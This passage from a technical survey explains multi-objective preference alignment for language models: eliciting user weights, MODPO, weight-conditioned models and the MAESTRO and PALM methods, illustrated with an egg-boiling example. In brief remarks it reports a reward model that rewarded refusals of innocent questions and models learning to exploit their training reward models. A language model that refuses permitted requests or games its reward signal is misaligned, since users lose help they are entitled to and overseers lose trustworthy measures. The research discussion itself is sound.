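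Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the number of long answers, as expected. The change also prevents empty answers from earning the length reward.

This condition changes what the length dimension measures, however. If conciseness in the egg example counted only for answers with an accuracy of at least 0.8, A would score 0 for conciseness. A cook with u = 0.9 would then receive B, and A would not be selected under any weights. The developer therefore sets a minimum accuracy for everyone, including users who would have accepted a less accurate answer.

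## Finding a user's weights

Once the dimensions have scores, the developer needs each user's weights. A user can state them as numbers, choose a preset, or compare pairs of answers. The developer can also infer them from the user's earlier choices.

### Stated numbers and presets

The thresholds in the egg example are hard to guess, so a user who states a weight can get an answer they did not want. The user may be describing how important a quality is in general. Someone who says that accuracy matters four times as much as brevity may be thinking of plainly wrong answers rather than the choice between B and C.

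Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, give the example of someone planning a route who rates scenery at 3, traffic at 2 and road surface at 1. Because people find such ratings hard to give, the researchers ask users only which of two options they prefer. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, also argue that users struggle to specify the weights they want.

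Presets let the user pick a name instead of setting numbers. "Brief", "balanced" and "thorough" could stand for u = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which select A, B and C. The preset doesn't have to match the user's weight exactly, since a user with u = 0.4 who picks "balanced" still gets B. But the user has to guess what each name will produce, so it helps to show a sample answer next to each one.

Users can also state their preferences as written instructions. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach against PReF, its own method, which learns a user's weights from comparisons. The test used PRISM, a collection of conversations and preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Answers that followed the participants' own instructions beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 76.7% of the time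 after 5 comparisons and 80.2% after 10. However, language models judged the answers and also supplied extra preference labels for the experiment, so PReF may have partly learned which answers language models rate highly.

### Two comparisons settle the egg question

Suppose the user sees A and B and picks B. If the choice reflects their weights, u is below 0.571. If they also pick B over C, u is above 0.273. B is then the best answer for any u between these two values, so the developer doesn't need to know u more precisely for this question.

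Another question might require a more precise estimate of u. If its shorter answer gains 0.3 in conciseness and loses 0.2 in accuracy, the shorter answer is better when u is above 0.4. Because 0.4 lies inside the current interval, the user's choice between the two answers would narrow u to between 0.273 and 0.4 or between 0.4 and 0.571.

The order of the comparisons affects how many the user has to make. Suppose every u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the user compares A and B first, there is a 43% chance that they pick A, which is then the best answer, so they can stop. This order takes 1.57 comparisons on average. Starting with A and C always takes two, because B could still be best whichever one the user picks.

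With more dimensions, each choice cuts the simplex along the line or plane where

w · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] = 0

and rules out the weights on one side. For three dimensions, this means cutting a triangle with a straight line and keeping one piece. The developer can stop once a single policy is best, or close enough to best, for all the weights that remain.

### An algorithm with a guarantee

Shao and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for any number of dimensions K. Users compare whole policies because comparing single outcomes can be misleading. If one policy gives good or bad outcomes at random and another always gives mediocre ones, comparing one outcome from each doesn't show which policy the user prefers.

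1. **Find policies whose value vectors span the space.** The algorithm computes the best policy for each dimension alone, and the user's comparisons pick out the (approximately) best of these as a benchmark. The algorithm then looks in directions at right angles to the value vectors it already has, and adds the policy that reaches furthest in one of them. It stops when no policy adds a new direction.
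2. **Estimate value ratios.** The user compares each added policy with the benchmark, diluted by a policy that does nothing. If the user is indifferent between the added policy and one that follows the benchmark 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing, the added policy is worth 0.8 times as much as the benchmark.
3. **Solve for the weights.** Each ratio α gives a linear equation, w · V^added = α(w · V^benchmark). Setting the benchmark's value to 1 fixes the overall scale.

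In this example, a user has u = 0.5 and cannot distinguish policies whose values differ by 0.01 or less. Answer A scores highest on conciseness, and answer C scores highest on accuracy. The user prefers A, so the benchmark policy is to always give A. C's score vector has the largest component perpendicular to A's, so the added policy is to always give C.

The search for the ratio starts at 4, then tries 2, 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. At 0.875, the user compares C, worth 0.575, with a policy that gives A seven times in eight and nothing otherwise, worth 0.569. They cannot tell the difference, so the search stops. The equation is then

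0.2w₁ + 0.95w₂ = 0.875(0.9w₁ + 0.4w₂)

Rescaling the solution so that the weights sum to 1 gives u = 0.505, close to the true value. This took seven comparisons, although two would have been enough to choose B. The algorithm is more useful when there are too many policies to compare directly.

The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The developer must know the decision process and be able to compute the best policy for any weights. Doing nothing must score zero on every dimension. When comparing two policies, the user must always name the better one if their values differ by more than a threshold ε, and otherwise call them indistinguishable.

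Under these assumptions, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to K log(K/ε). The chosen policy's value falls short of the best by at most the cube root of ε times a factor that grows with K. For a user who can detect differences a thousand times smaller, each ratio takes about ten more comparisons, but the upper limit on this loss shrinks only tenfold. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better dependence on ε is possible.

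For a language model, they suggest that doing nothing could mean giving no answer. But an empty answer would get the top conciseness score under a length-based measure, which breaks the assumption that an empty answer scores zero. The zero point of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary, so the developer would have to set it at the empty answer. Computation is also a problem, because the algorithm computes the best policy up to about K² times for one user, and each time would mean training a language model. Most of that work can be reused for later users, since only the choice of benchmark and the ratios depend on the user.

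A list of token probabilities would mean little to a person, so Shao and colleagues also show how to represent a policy by at most K + 1 possible outcomes, each with a percentage, whose weighted average exactly equals the policy's value vector. For example, a drive to the airport might take 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. A random sample of outcomes could miss a rare accident.

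### Noisy choices

Real users sometimes pick the answer that is worse for them. The usual model is logistic, as in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(κ w · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

The number κ measures how consistently the user picks the better answer. With κ = 10, a user with u = 0.5 picks B over A 62% of the time and B over C 78% of the time. They choose correctly both times only 48% of the time, so two comparisons are no longer enough.

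If the errors were independent, the user would have to compare A and B about 43 times for the majority to favour B with 95% probability. But the choices that are hardest to get right also matter least. A is worth only 0.05 less to this user than B.

To fit the weights, let θ = κw and let d_i be the chosen answer's scores minus the rejected answer's scores in comparison i. Shenfeld and colleagues minimise

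−Σ_i log σ(θ · d_i) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The first part is small when θ predicts the user's choices well. If some weights explain every choice, the first part keeps falling as θ grows, and the second part keeps θ from growing without limit. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. If no entry of θ is negative, dividing θ by the sum of its entries gives weights on the simplex.

To choose the next pair, PReF tracks how much the earlier choices reveal about the weights in each direction of score space, then generates two answers that differ in the direction where the weights are least certain. If the earlier pairs differed mainly in length, for example, the next pair might differ in accuracy. In the researchers' tests, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. But the method reduces uncertainty about the weights everywhere, including where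 it no longer affects the answer. Once the user's choices are enough to select B, learning whether u is 0.4 or 0.5 doesn't improve the answer about eggs.

### When comparisons cannot reveal the weights

Sometimes no number of comparisons can determine w. If the scores for brevity and conciseness always agree, weights of 0.2 on brevity, 0.3 on conciseness and 0.5 on accuracy predict the same choices as weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Both sets of weights also select the same policy, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the scores keep agreeing. If the two scores differ on a later model's answers, the developer will need new comparisons. For a similar reason, Shao and colleagues' guarantee covers the value of the chosen policy and not the accuracy of w.

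Error-free choices also cannot reveal the overall size of w, because it doesn't affect them. Noisy choices do reveal the size of θ.

Pooling comparisons from many people loses more information. Suppose half of a population ranks the egg answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits the votes evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If all six rankings were equally common, every pair would still split evenly, but B would be the favourite of a third of the people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that when the values people place on answers follow a joint normal distribution, pairwise choices cannot reveal how those values are correlated. The paper therefore uses choices among three answers.

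### Learning the components from other users

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that one person's interactions are often too few to learn from. PReF and LoRe solve this by learning a small set of reward components from many users. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of these components, so the system only has to find a few weights for a new user. The components replace dimensions such as conciseness and accuracy, which a developer would have to choose in advance.

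LoRe learns to turn an existing reward model's internal representation of an answer into several scores. It fits these scores and the training users' weights together, using the logistic model and keeping the weights on the simplex. For a new user, it fits only the weights. The table shows how often it correctly predicted a new user's choice between two unseen answers.

| New users | Comparisons per user | One reward for everyone | LoRe |
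|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| 1,000 simulated, least diverse | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| 20 people judging summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 643 participants in PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users chose between answers by applying fixed weights to the scores of ten reward models, which is the kind of preference LoRe assumes, so the results for real people are more informative. LoRe's advantage over a single reward was substantial on PRISM but small on the Reddit summaries, even though the people judging the summaries had made many more comparisons.

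Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices determined their weights, and in the last 15 they compared a default GPT-4o answer with a version personalised for them. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The components came entirely from simulated users, so their success with real users is encouraging. But the volunteers did not see answers personalised for somebody else, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

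PReF needs several users to judge the same pairs of answers, so the researchers had to add simulated labels to PRISM. More components can describe users in more detail, but they require more comparisons. With 40 comparisons per user, using more than six components brought little further improvement.

Learned components have no fixed meaning. In the egg example, we could replace conciseness c and accuracy a with their sum and difference:

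u·c + (1 − u)·a = 0.5(c + a) + (u − 0.5)(c − a)

A user with u = 0.3 then has weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and every prediction stays the same. More generally, changing the weights can undo any invertible linear change of the components, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out. LoRe requires the weights to stay on the simplex, which excludes some of these changes, including the one in this example.

Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the components from the answers with the highest and lowest scores. Some labels, such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", matched qualities the researchers had used to simulate the users. But a user who wants to give accuracy more weight may find that no component measures accuracy alone.

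### When the dimensions themselves are unknown

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study what a developer can learn about the dimensions from people's comparisons. Earlier methods usually ask people about one objective at a time, or assume that people combine the objectives using weights before they answer. Drago and colleagues instead let a person say that one option is better, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable because each is better in a different way. The developer has to know the number of dimensions, but not how each option scores on them.

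In this model, a larger total difference across the dimensions makes a clear preference more likely, and a larger spread among the differences makes "incomparable" more likely. For example, if answer B scores 0.3 lower than answer A on conciseness and 0.4 higher on accuracy, the total difference is only 0.1 but the spread is large. If B instead scores 0.3 higher on both dimensions, the total is 0.6 and the spread is zero.

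If the comparisons are varied enough, this model can recover the sum of the scores. With two dimensions, it can also recover the separate scores, but not which is which or how strongly the conflict between them counts. With three or more, infinitely many sets of dimensions fit the answers equally well.

Suppose one option is better than another by (3, 0, 0) on three dimensions. Subtracting each component from twice the average of the three gives (−1, 2, 2), which has the same total and the same spread. Transforming every difference this way does not change the model's predictions, so a developer could learn the transformed dimensions without knowing it. If a user then put all their weight on the first learned dimension, their weights on the true dimensions would be −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and the resulting policy would work against the quality they seemed to have chosen.

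Equal weights are safe because the weighted score then depends only on the sum of the dimensions. Weights close to equal also correspond to some valid weights on the true dimensions, though not necessarily the ones the user intended. A developer needs other information, such as a separate score for conciseness, to name the dimensions reliably.

### Inferring weights from past choices

In *Drift*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) choose named attributes in advance, such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical", and infer a user's weights from the user's past choices. They cite psychological research suggesting that people's stated preferences often differ from the preferences behind their behaviour.

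Drift scores answers on each attribute without a trained reward model. For emotion, the score is the log probability that a small language model assigns to the answer when given the instruction "You are an emotional AI assistant", minus the log probability it assigns when given "You are an AI assistant".

For every past choice, Drift subtracts the rejected answer's scores from the chosen answer's. It adds up these differences over all the choices and scales the total so that the squared weights sum to 1. The weights can therefore be negative. For one PRISM participant who used language models only to learn languages, "concise" had the highest value, 1.46 before scaling, and "old-fashioned" the lowest, −1.19.

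Adding up differences is fast, but the result depends on which pairs the user saw. With the egg scores, picking B over A and B over C once each gives a total of (0.1, 0.25), which selects B. If the user picks B over A twice and B over C once, the total is (−0.2, 0.65), which selects C even though the user picked B over C. A logistic fit can avoid this, because some weights are consistent with all three choices.

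The researchers tried a logistic method and found it unstable with few examples. But their version labelled each answer as good or bad on its own, unlike the pairwise model that PReF and LoRe use.

On simulated users, Drift predicted choices better from 50 examples than an ordinary reward model did from 500. The researchers also tested it on six PRISM participants who had each judged more than 50 pairs. For one of them, it reached about 70% accuracy with 50 examples. With 40 examples, ordinary reward models did little better than chance on these participants. The PRISM results are weak evidence about typical users, because they cover only six people, who gave far more feedback than the typical participant's 20 or so examples.

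Demonstrations and ordinary language can also carry information about a user's weights. According to *LEMUR* (2026), a system called Promptable Behaviors infers weights from either of these, or from comparisons. A user who asks a language model to shorten an answer, for example, shows that they would give up some detail for conciseness, but not how much.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

One set of weights may not suit everything a person asks. The cookbook writer may want B or C while working on a recipe and A while cooking dinner. Xie and colleagues note that preferences can change with the situation, even for the same person and question.

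Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small model to predict the weights from the prompt. Its training examples are answers that people preferred. For each one, the target weights come from the answer's own scores:

w_k = exp(r_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. The reasoning is that a preferred answer shows what balance of qualities suits the prompt.

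However, a high score on a dimension doesn't mean that people care about it. If people prefer C, with scores of 0.2 and 0.95, then τ = 1 gives u = 0.32, but B scores highest under those weights. With τ = 0.5, u is 0.18 and C scores highest. The result also depends on each score's zero point. Adding 1 to every conciseness score doesn't change the ranking of answers under any fixed weights, but if people prefer B, it raises the target for u at τ = 1 from 0.45 to 0.69, and A then scores highest. The formula also doesn't use the rejected answer's scores, so a quality that both answers share can still get a large weight.

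The method still did well in tests with four dimensions: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4o as the judge, a model trained with predicted weights won 63.5% of comparisons with a fixed GPT-4 model, while one trained with equal weights won 44.2%. Equal weights were a weak baseline, since the model won 48.5% before any preference training. A model trained with the best single-reward method won 62.0%.

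Liu and colleagues also state a theorem comparing the two approaches. It gives a lower bound on how far fixed weights fall short of the ideal, and a lower bound for predicted weights that approaches zero with more training data. A lower bound near zero allows a small shortfall but doesn't guarantee one, so the theorem as stated does not prove that predicted weights are better.

Preference Orchestrator gives the same weights to everyone who enters the same prompt. It can provide a sensible default, but it cannot distinguish the cook from the cookbook writer if both just ask how long to boil an egg.

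*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) presents CODuel, a system that considers both the question and the user when choosing among six preset teaching styles, including rigorous proofs, worked examples and a concise cheat sheet. For each question, it shows answers in two styles, and the student picks one. Each student has a weight for every style, plus a weight for how closely their choices follow a rating of how well the style suits the question. The same student can therefore get a proof for one question and worked examples for another.

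Students see both answers, so showing a poor one only to learn about their preferences serves them less well. Puech and colleagues measure this by adding up how far both answers fall short of the student's best option. In the egg example, showing A and C to a user with u = 0.5 gives a total shortfall of 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175. Showing A and B gives 0.05, the smallest possible total when the two answers must differ.

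CODuel starts with no data and learns from each student what later students are likely to prefer. Over sessions of 24 questions, it removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs. The same kind of model removed a little under twice as much when the researchers fitted it to each student's preferences in hindsight.

A language model played all the students. To check its choices, two of the researchers judged which answer the described student would prefer in 204 comparisons. The model agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and with the other 73%. The two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time, even though they had read the same descriptions.

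CODuel assumes that a student's preferences stay the same throughout a session. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which uses comparisons to match users with language models, allows preferences to change. It assigns probabilities to several hidden objectives the user might have and updates those probabilities during the interaction, so it could adjust when a cookbook writer switches from writing to making dinner.

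## Training models for many weightings

The simplest way to train models for different weightings is to run reinforcement learning once for each weight vector. This is called multi-objective RLHF, or MORLHF. Each run is ordinary RLHF with the weighted scores combined into a single reward. The weights are not an input to the model, so a user with different weights needs another run and another copy of the model.

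With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two dimensions, 66 for three, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that eleven runs on Llama-2-7B took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 hours each. At that rate, training a model for every weight vector in ten dimensions would take one GPU nearly 100 years.

### Training on comparisons instead

One way to cut the cost is to make each run cheaper. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between answers, without reinforcement learning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended it to several dimensions. Their method, MODPO, starts from the formula for the best penalised policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

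w · r(x, y) = β log[π_w(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z_w(x)

Suppose people have compared pairs of answers on one dimension, k. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their choices depend on the difference in r_k, which we can isolate from the weighted sum:

r_k(x, y) = (1/w_k) · [w · r(x, y) − Σ_{j≠k} w_j r_j(x, y)]

Now substitute the first equation into the second and take the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Z_w depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Writing ℓ(y) for log[π_w(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], this leaves

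r_k(y₁) − r_k(y₂) = (β/w_k) · [ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)] − (1/w_k) · Σ_{j≠k} w_j [r_j(y₁) − r_j(y₂)]

MODPO minimises the average of −log σ(right-hand side), where y₁ is the answer people chose and y₂ is the one they rejected. The model being trained replaces π_w, and reward models provide the scores on the other dimensions. The last term is called the margin. When w_k is 1, the margin is zero and β/w_k equals β, so MODPO is the same as DPO.

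The formula gives the correct result in the egg example. At u = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the best policy gives B more often than A by a factor of e^0.5, and the reference model gives both equally often. If people compare A and B on accuracy, the first term is (0.1/0.5) × 0.5 = 0.1. B's conciseness is 0.3 lower than A's, so subtracting the margin adds 0.3, which makes the total 0.4, the true difference in accuracy.

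With enough comparisons and accurate reward models, the loss is lowest when the right-hand side equals the true difference for every pair. This determines the ratio between the model's probabilities for any two answers, and therefore the whole policy, because the probabilities sum to 1. MODPO therefore has the same optimum as MORLHF. The weight on dimension k must be positive, though, and a small weight magnifies errors in the other rewards. With two dimensions and w_k = 0.05, the margin multiplies an error in the other reward by 19.

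Training one model for safety took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF. Training one for long answers to questions took 9.4 and 34.0 GPU hours, respectively. When two reward models simulated the human feedback, MODPO's trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness were at least as good as MORLHF's. MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is harmless and easy to learn through reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues used only automatic evaluators, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed a difference.

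The developer can train the reward models for the margin once and reuse them, but still has to train a separate language model for each weight vector. Training eleven safety models would take about 44 GPU hours.

### One model that takes the weights as input

A conditioned model avoids the separate runs by receiving the weights along with the prompt. Developers have tried several ways of feeding them in.

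*Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights. RiC labels each training answer with the scores it received and trains the model to reproduce the answer from the question and the label. For the egg question, answer B would have the label "conciseness 0.6, accuracy 0.8". Later training rounds add high-scoring answers that the model has written. A separate formula turns a user's weights into target scores.

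RiC needs only supervised fine-tuning, and its developers reported using about 10% of the GPU hours of multi-objective reinforcement learning. But anyone training a model with RiC has to know the range of each score, and some combinations of target scores are impossible. For instance, no answer to the egg question scores 0.9 on conciseness and 0.95 on accuracy, so a model given that target has no training example to follow.

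**Weights inside the network.** Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the weights in the model's adapters. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a large matrix of fixed parameters. Panacea builds each adapter from simple matrices of rank one:

W = W₀ + Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ + s · Σ_k w_k a_k b_kᵀ

W₀ is the original matrix. The first sum has eight components shared by all users, with learned strengths σ_i. The second has one component per preference dimension, and each component's strength is the user's weight for that dimension times a learned scale s. For a user with u = 0.3, the conciseness component has strength 0.3s and the accuracy component 0.7s. Each matrix needs its own scale, and fixing the scale in advance made the results much worse.

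On helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea achieved a better Pareto front than eleven separately trained models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one dimension helped with the other. A model trained for a single weighting should be able to do at least as well at that weighting, so the result also suggests that the separate runs had not reached their optimum. With conciseness as a third dimension, Panacea's results spread evenly over the trade-offs, while those from merging single-reward models mostly bunched in one corner. The largest experiment had ten dimensions, but used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

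**Weights in the prompt.** The simplest way to give a model the weights is to write them before the question, as in "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained models at Google to follow such weights. For each prompt, their method, MO-ODPO, draws a weight vector and samples two answers from the current model. It labels the answer with the higher weighted reward as preferred, then applies the DPO loss. If the model samples A and B for the egg question, the preferred answer is B at u = 0.5 and A at u = 0.6, so the model learns to use the weights. If the two answers are nearly identical, changing the weights is unlikely to change the label, and the model learns little about how to use them.

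MO-ODPO gave better trade-offs between rewards than RiC, prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning and merged reinforcement-learning models. Merging two DPO-trained models gave higher scores than MO-ODPO on each reward alone, but worse trade-offs between the rewards. MO-ODPO also beat every alternative in comparisons judged by Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOC, a method that marks the weights with special tokens. MOC maximises the weighted reward and also penalises the squared distance between the average reward vector and the weight vector once the distance exceeds a tolerance. At each step, it balances these two aims to find an update that improves both, if one exists.

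The second aim can penalize an answer that is better for the user. With equal weights, the target is (0.5, 0.5). An answer with those scores has no penalty, while B, at (0.6, 0.8), has a mean squared distance of 0.05, even though B is better on both dimensions. The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, since the weights lie between 0 and 1 but a reward model's scores can fall outside that range.

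Even so, MOC did well in the researchers' experiments. Its hypervolume, a measure of how much of the score space a set of models covers, was 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for MORLHF and 6.7 for RiC. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC scored 10.2, MORLHF 9.0 and RiC 9.3. MORLHF had only five weightings while the others had eleven, which puts it at a disadvantage on this measure. MOC also showed no obvious decline on weight vectors it had not been trained on.

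Some conditioned models compute their own weights. In *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small network predicts weights from the prompt and adds a transformed version of them to the language model's last hidden state. Part of the network's training signal comes from the same formula as in Preference Orchestrator, so its weights too can reflect which scores are high rather than which qualities people care about.

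### Why the training weights matter

For a conditioned model, the usual objective is an average over weight vectors drawn from a distribution p:

maximise E_{w∼p}[w · V(w) − β · KL(w)]

Here V(w) is the value vector when the model receives w, and KL(w) is the model's divergence from the reference model. If the model could learn the best policy for every w independently, the choice of p would hardly matter, as long as p covered the whole simplex. Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front in this case. One of their assumptions is that the model can reach the best value for every weight vector. They call the assumptions easy to satisfy, but a developer would mostly want to know whether this one holds.

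In practice, all the weightings share the same parameters and a limited amount of training. Suppose a model has not yet learned to adapt its answers to the weighting, and 80% of the weightings it trains on have u = 0.9 and 20% have u = 0.1. Giving everyone A scores 0.77 on average and giving everyone B scores 0.65, so training favours A. Someone with u = 0.1 then gets an answer worth 0.45 to them instead of 0.875. If the aim were to maximise the lowest score across weightings, B would be better, because its minimum is 0.62 and A's is 0.45.

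If a group of weightings has probability q, raising the reward by Δ for all other weightings while lowering it by Δ for this group changes the average reward by (1 − 2q)Δ, which is an improvement whenever q is below one half. One could defend this trade as best on average if the training distribution matched the real users, but developers usually choose the distribution before they know the users.

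The standard choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has a positive parameter α_k for each dimension. With two dimensions, the density of u is proportional to

u^(α₁−1) · (1 − u)^(α₂−1)

If both parameters are 1, every u is equally likely. Lowering both equally makes u more likely to fall near the ends of the simplex, where one quality has nearly all the weight, and raising both equally makes it more likely to fall near the middle.

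Gupta and colleagues found that the choice of this parameter strongly affected how well MO-ODPO worked. On questions where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, low values produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, high values produced a model that made almost the same compromise for every weight vector. The best value was 1.0 on the first task and 0.7 on the second. Finding it requires repeated training runs, which offset some of the savings from having a single model.

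### MAESTRO: moving towards the weights served worst

MAESTRO, the method in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026), adjusts the Dirichlet distribution during training instead. Its aim is

max over the model, min over α, of E_{w∼Dir(α)}[w · V(w)]

The model tries to raise the weighted reward, while the distribution shifts towards weights for which that reward is low. The prompt begins with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and a description of each quality. Both parameters start at 1, and each round has four steps:

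1. **Draw weights and generate answers.** MAESTRO draws eight weight vectors from the current distribution, and the model answers one prompt with each.
2. **Compare the scores.** For each dimension, MAESTRO replaces an answer's score with a smoothed rank among the eight answers, so that a reward with large numbers does not dominate. The user's weights combine the ranks into a payoff R.
3. **Shift the distribution.** MAESTRO raises or lowers each α_k according to which weights had low payoffs.
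4. **Update the model.** It draws 64 weight vectors from the new distribution, generates an answer for each, and applies PPO using the original scores.

For the third step, MAESTRO computes, for each dimension,

g_k = average of (R − R̄) · [log w_k − ψ(α_k) + ψ(Σ_j α_j)]

α_k ← α_k · exp(−η g_k)

R̄ is the average payoff, η sets the step size, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The term in square brackets measures how much a higher α_k would raise the probability of drawing this weight vector. A weight vector with a below-average payoff therefore shifts the parameters to make that vector more likely. The exponential keeps the parameters positive.

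Suppose a small batch has the weights u = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with payoffs of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, so the middle weighting did worst. When both parameters are 1, the square bracket is log w_k + 1, and g is about −0.023 for each dimension. With η = 0.1, both parameters rise to about 1.002. One batch has little effect, but if the middle weighting keeps doing badly, its share of the training gradually grows.

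The Dirichlet distribution spreads training over a neighbourhood of weight vectors. Using only the worst vector would be more direct, but training would then shift abruptly whenever a different vector became the worst. MAESTRO keeps each of the distribution's parameters between 0.001 and 100, which limits how narrow the neighbourhood can become.

A low payoff doesn't necessarily mean that the model could do better. In the egg example, even a perfect model has its lowest value in the middle of the simplex, so MAESTRO would keep training it there with no improvement possible. A better target would be the gap between the model's value and the best achievable value, but finding the latter requires training a separate model. The extra training does no harm if the model can represent the best policy for every weighting. Otherwise, it may take training away from weightings that have a higher value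 but more room for improvement.

The smoothed ranks also mean that the third step does not exactly follow the stated objective. The researchers call the update a heuristic and rely on experiments to justify it.

### How MAESTRO performed

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on two sets of questions for an assistant, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They also trained it to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards for summary quality and faithfulness to the post. They compared their method with MORLHF, RiC, Panacea, and two methods that merge separately trained models, Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups. In the experiments with two rewards, they tested each method on eleven weightings.

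The table gives the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five training runs. The last two columns show the mean weighted reward over the eleven weightings and the reward at the weighting where each method did worst.

| Method | GPU hours | Mean weighted reward | Lowest weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
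| RiC | 20.12 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO also did best on humour and helpfulness, where its lowest weighted reward was 1.08, compared with 0.67 for Bone Soups. Its front matched or exceeded that of MORLHF, which took 101.94 GPU hours over eleven runs, or about 9.3 hours per run. MAESTRO's single run is only slightly faster than one MORLHF run, so nearly all the GPU time it saves comes from needing one run instead of eleven.

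The lead over Panacea may partly reflect the setup. Zhong and colleagues found that Panacea clearly beat Rewarded Soups, but Panacea had the lower mean reward here. The MAESTRO researchers had no Panacea code that ran in their setting, so they wrote their own. They also tried MO-ODPO, which gave nearly the same answers for all weights even after four passes through the data. They attribute this to their setting, because Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer.

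To test the adaptive distribution, the researchers also trained MAESTRO with three fixed distributions. On HH-RLHF, a distribution concentrated in the middle, with both parameters at 5, was the best fixed choice for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. The adaptive version matched or beat all three on both pairs. This is better evidence for the adaptive distribution than the comparison with other methods, because only the distribution changed.

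MAESTRO had little advantage on summaries. Its hypervolume was 1.478, against 1.470 for Bone Soups, and its mean weighted reward was lower than those of Bone Soups and Panacea. The two rewards ranked pairs of summaries in the same order 44% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness. If two scores are almost unrelated, a model can often raise both, so changing the weights has little effect. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries for every weight vector, and even the separate MORLHF models differed only slightly.

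**Unseen reward models.** A model can learn to exploit the reward models it trained with. To check for this, the researchers rescored the existing answers with different reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, while RiC fell far behind the methods based on reinforcement learning, probably because it learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models. The BeaverTails result is clearer because the original harmlessness model rewarded refusals of innocent questions on HH-RLHF.

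Changing the weights in a prompt such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" barely changed the answers of the model from before reinforcement learning. A model that MAESTRO had trained on harmlessness and helpfulness was then prompted to balance humour and helpfulness, without further training. Another, trained on humour and helpfulness, was prompted to balance harmlessness and helpfulness. The range of scores was four to five times as wide as for the model without reinforcement learning.

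The trained models had therefore learned something general about following percentages. However, both pairs include helpfulness, so only one quality in each test was new. Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and a current model might follow such a prompt much better without extra training. Prompting takes little effort, so it is worth trying first.

### PALM: a small set of policies

A conditioned model has too many possible settings for anyone to inspect them all. PALM, Kim and colleagues' method, instead keeps a few policies and limits how much any user loses by having to choose from only these.

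This is possible because a policy that is best for one weight vector is nearly best for its neighbours. Suppose we move from weights w to weights v. For a fixed policy, the KL penalty stays the same and the weighted reward changes by (v − w) · V^π. Let Δ be the largest such change for any policy. If J_w(π) is the penalised value of π at w, then

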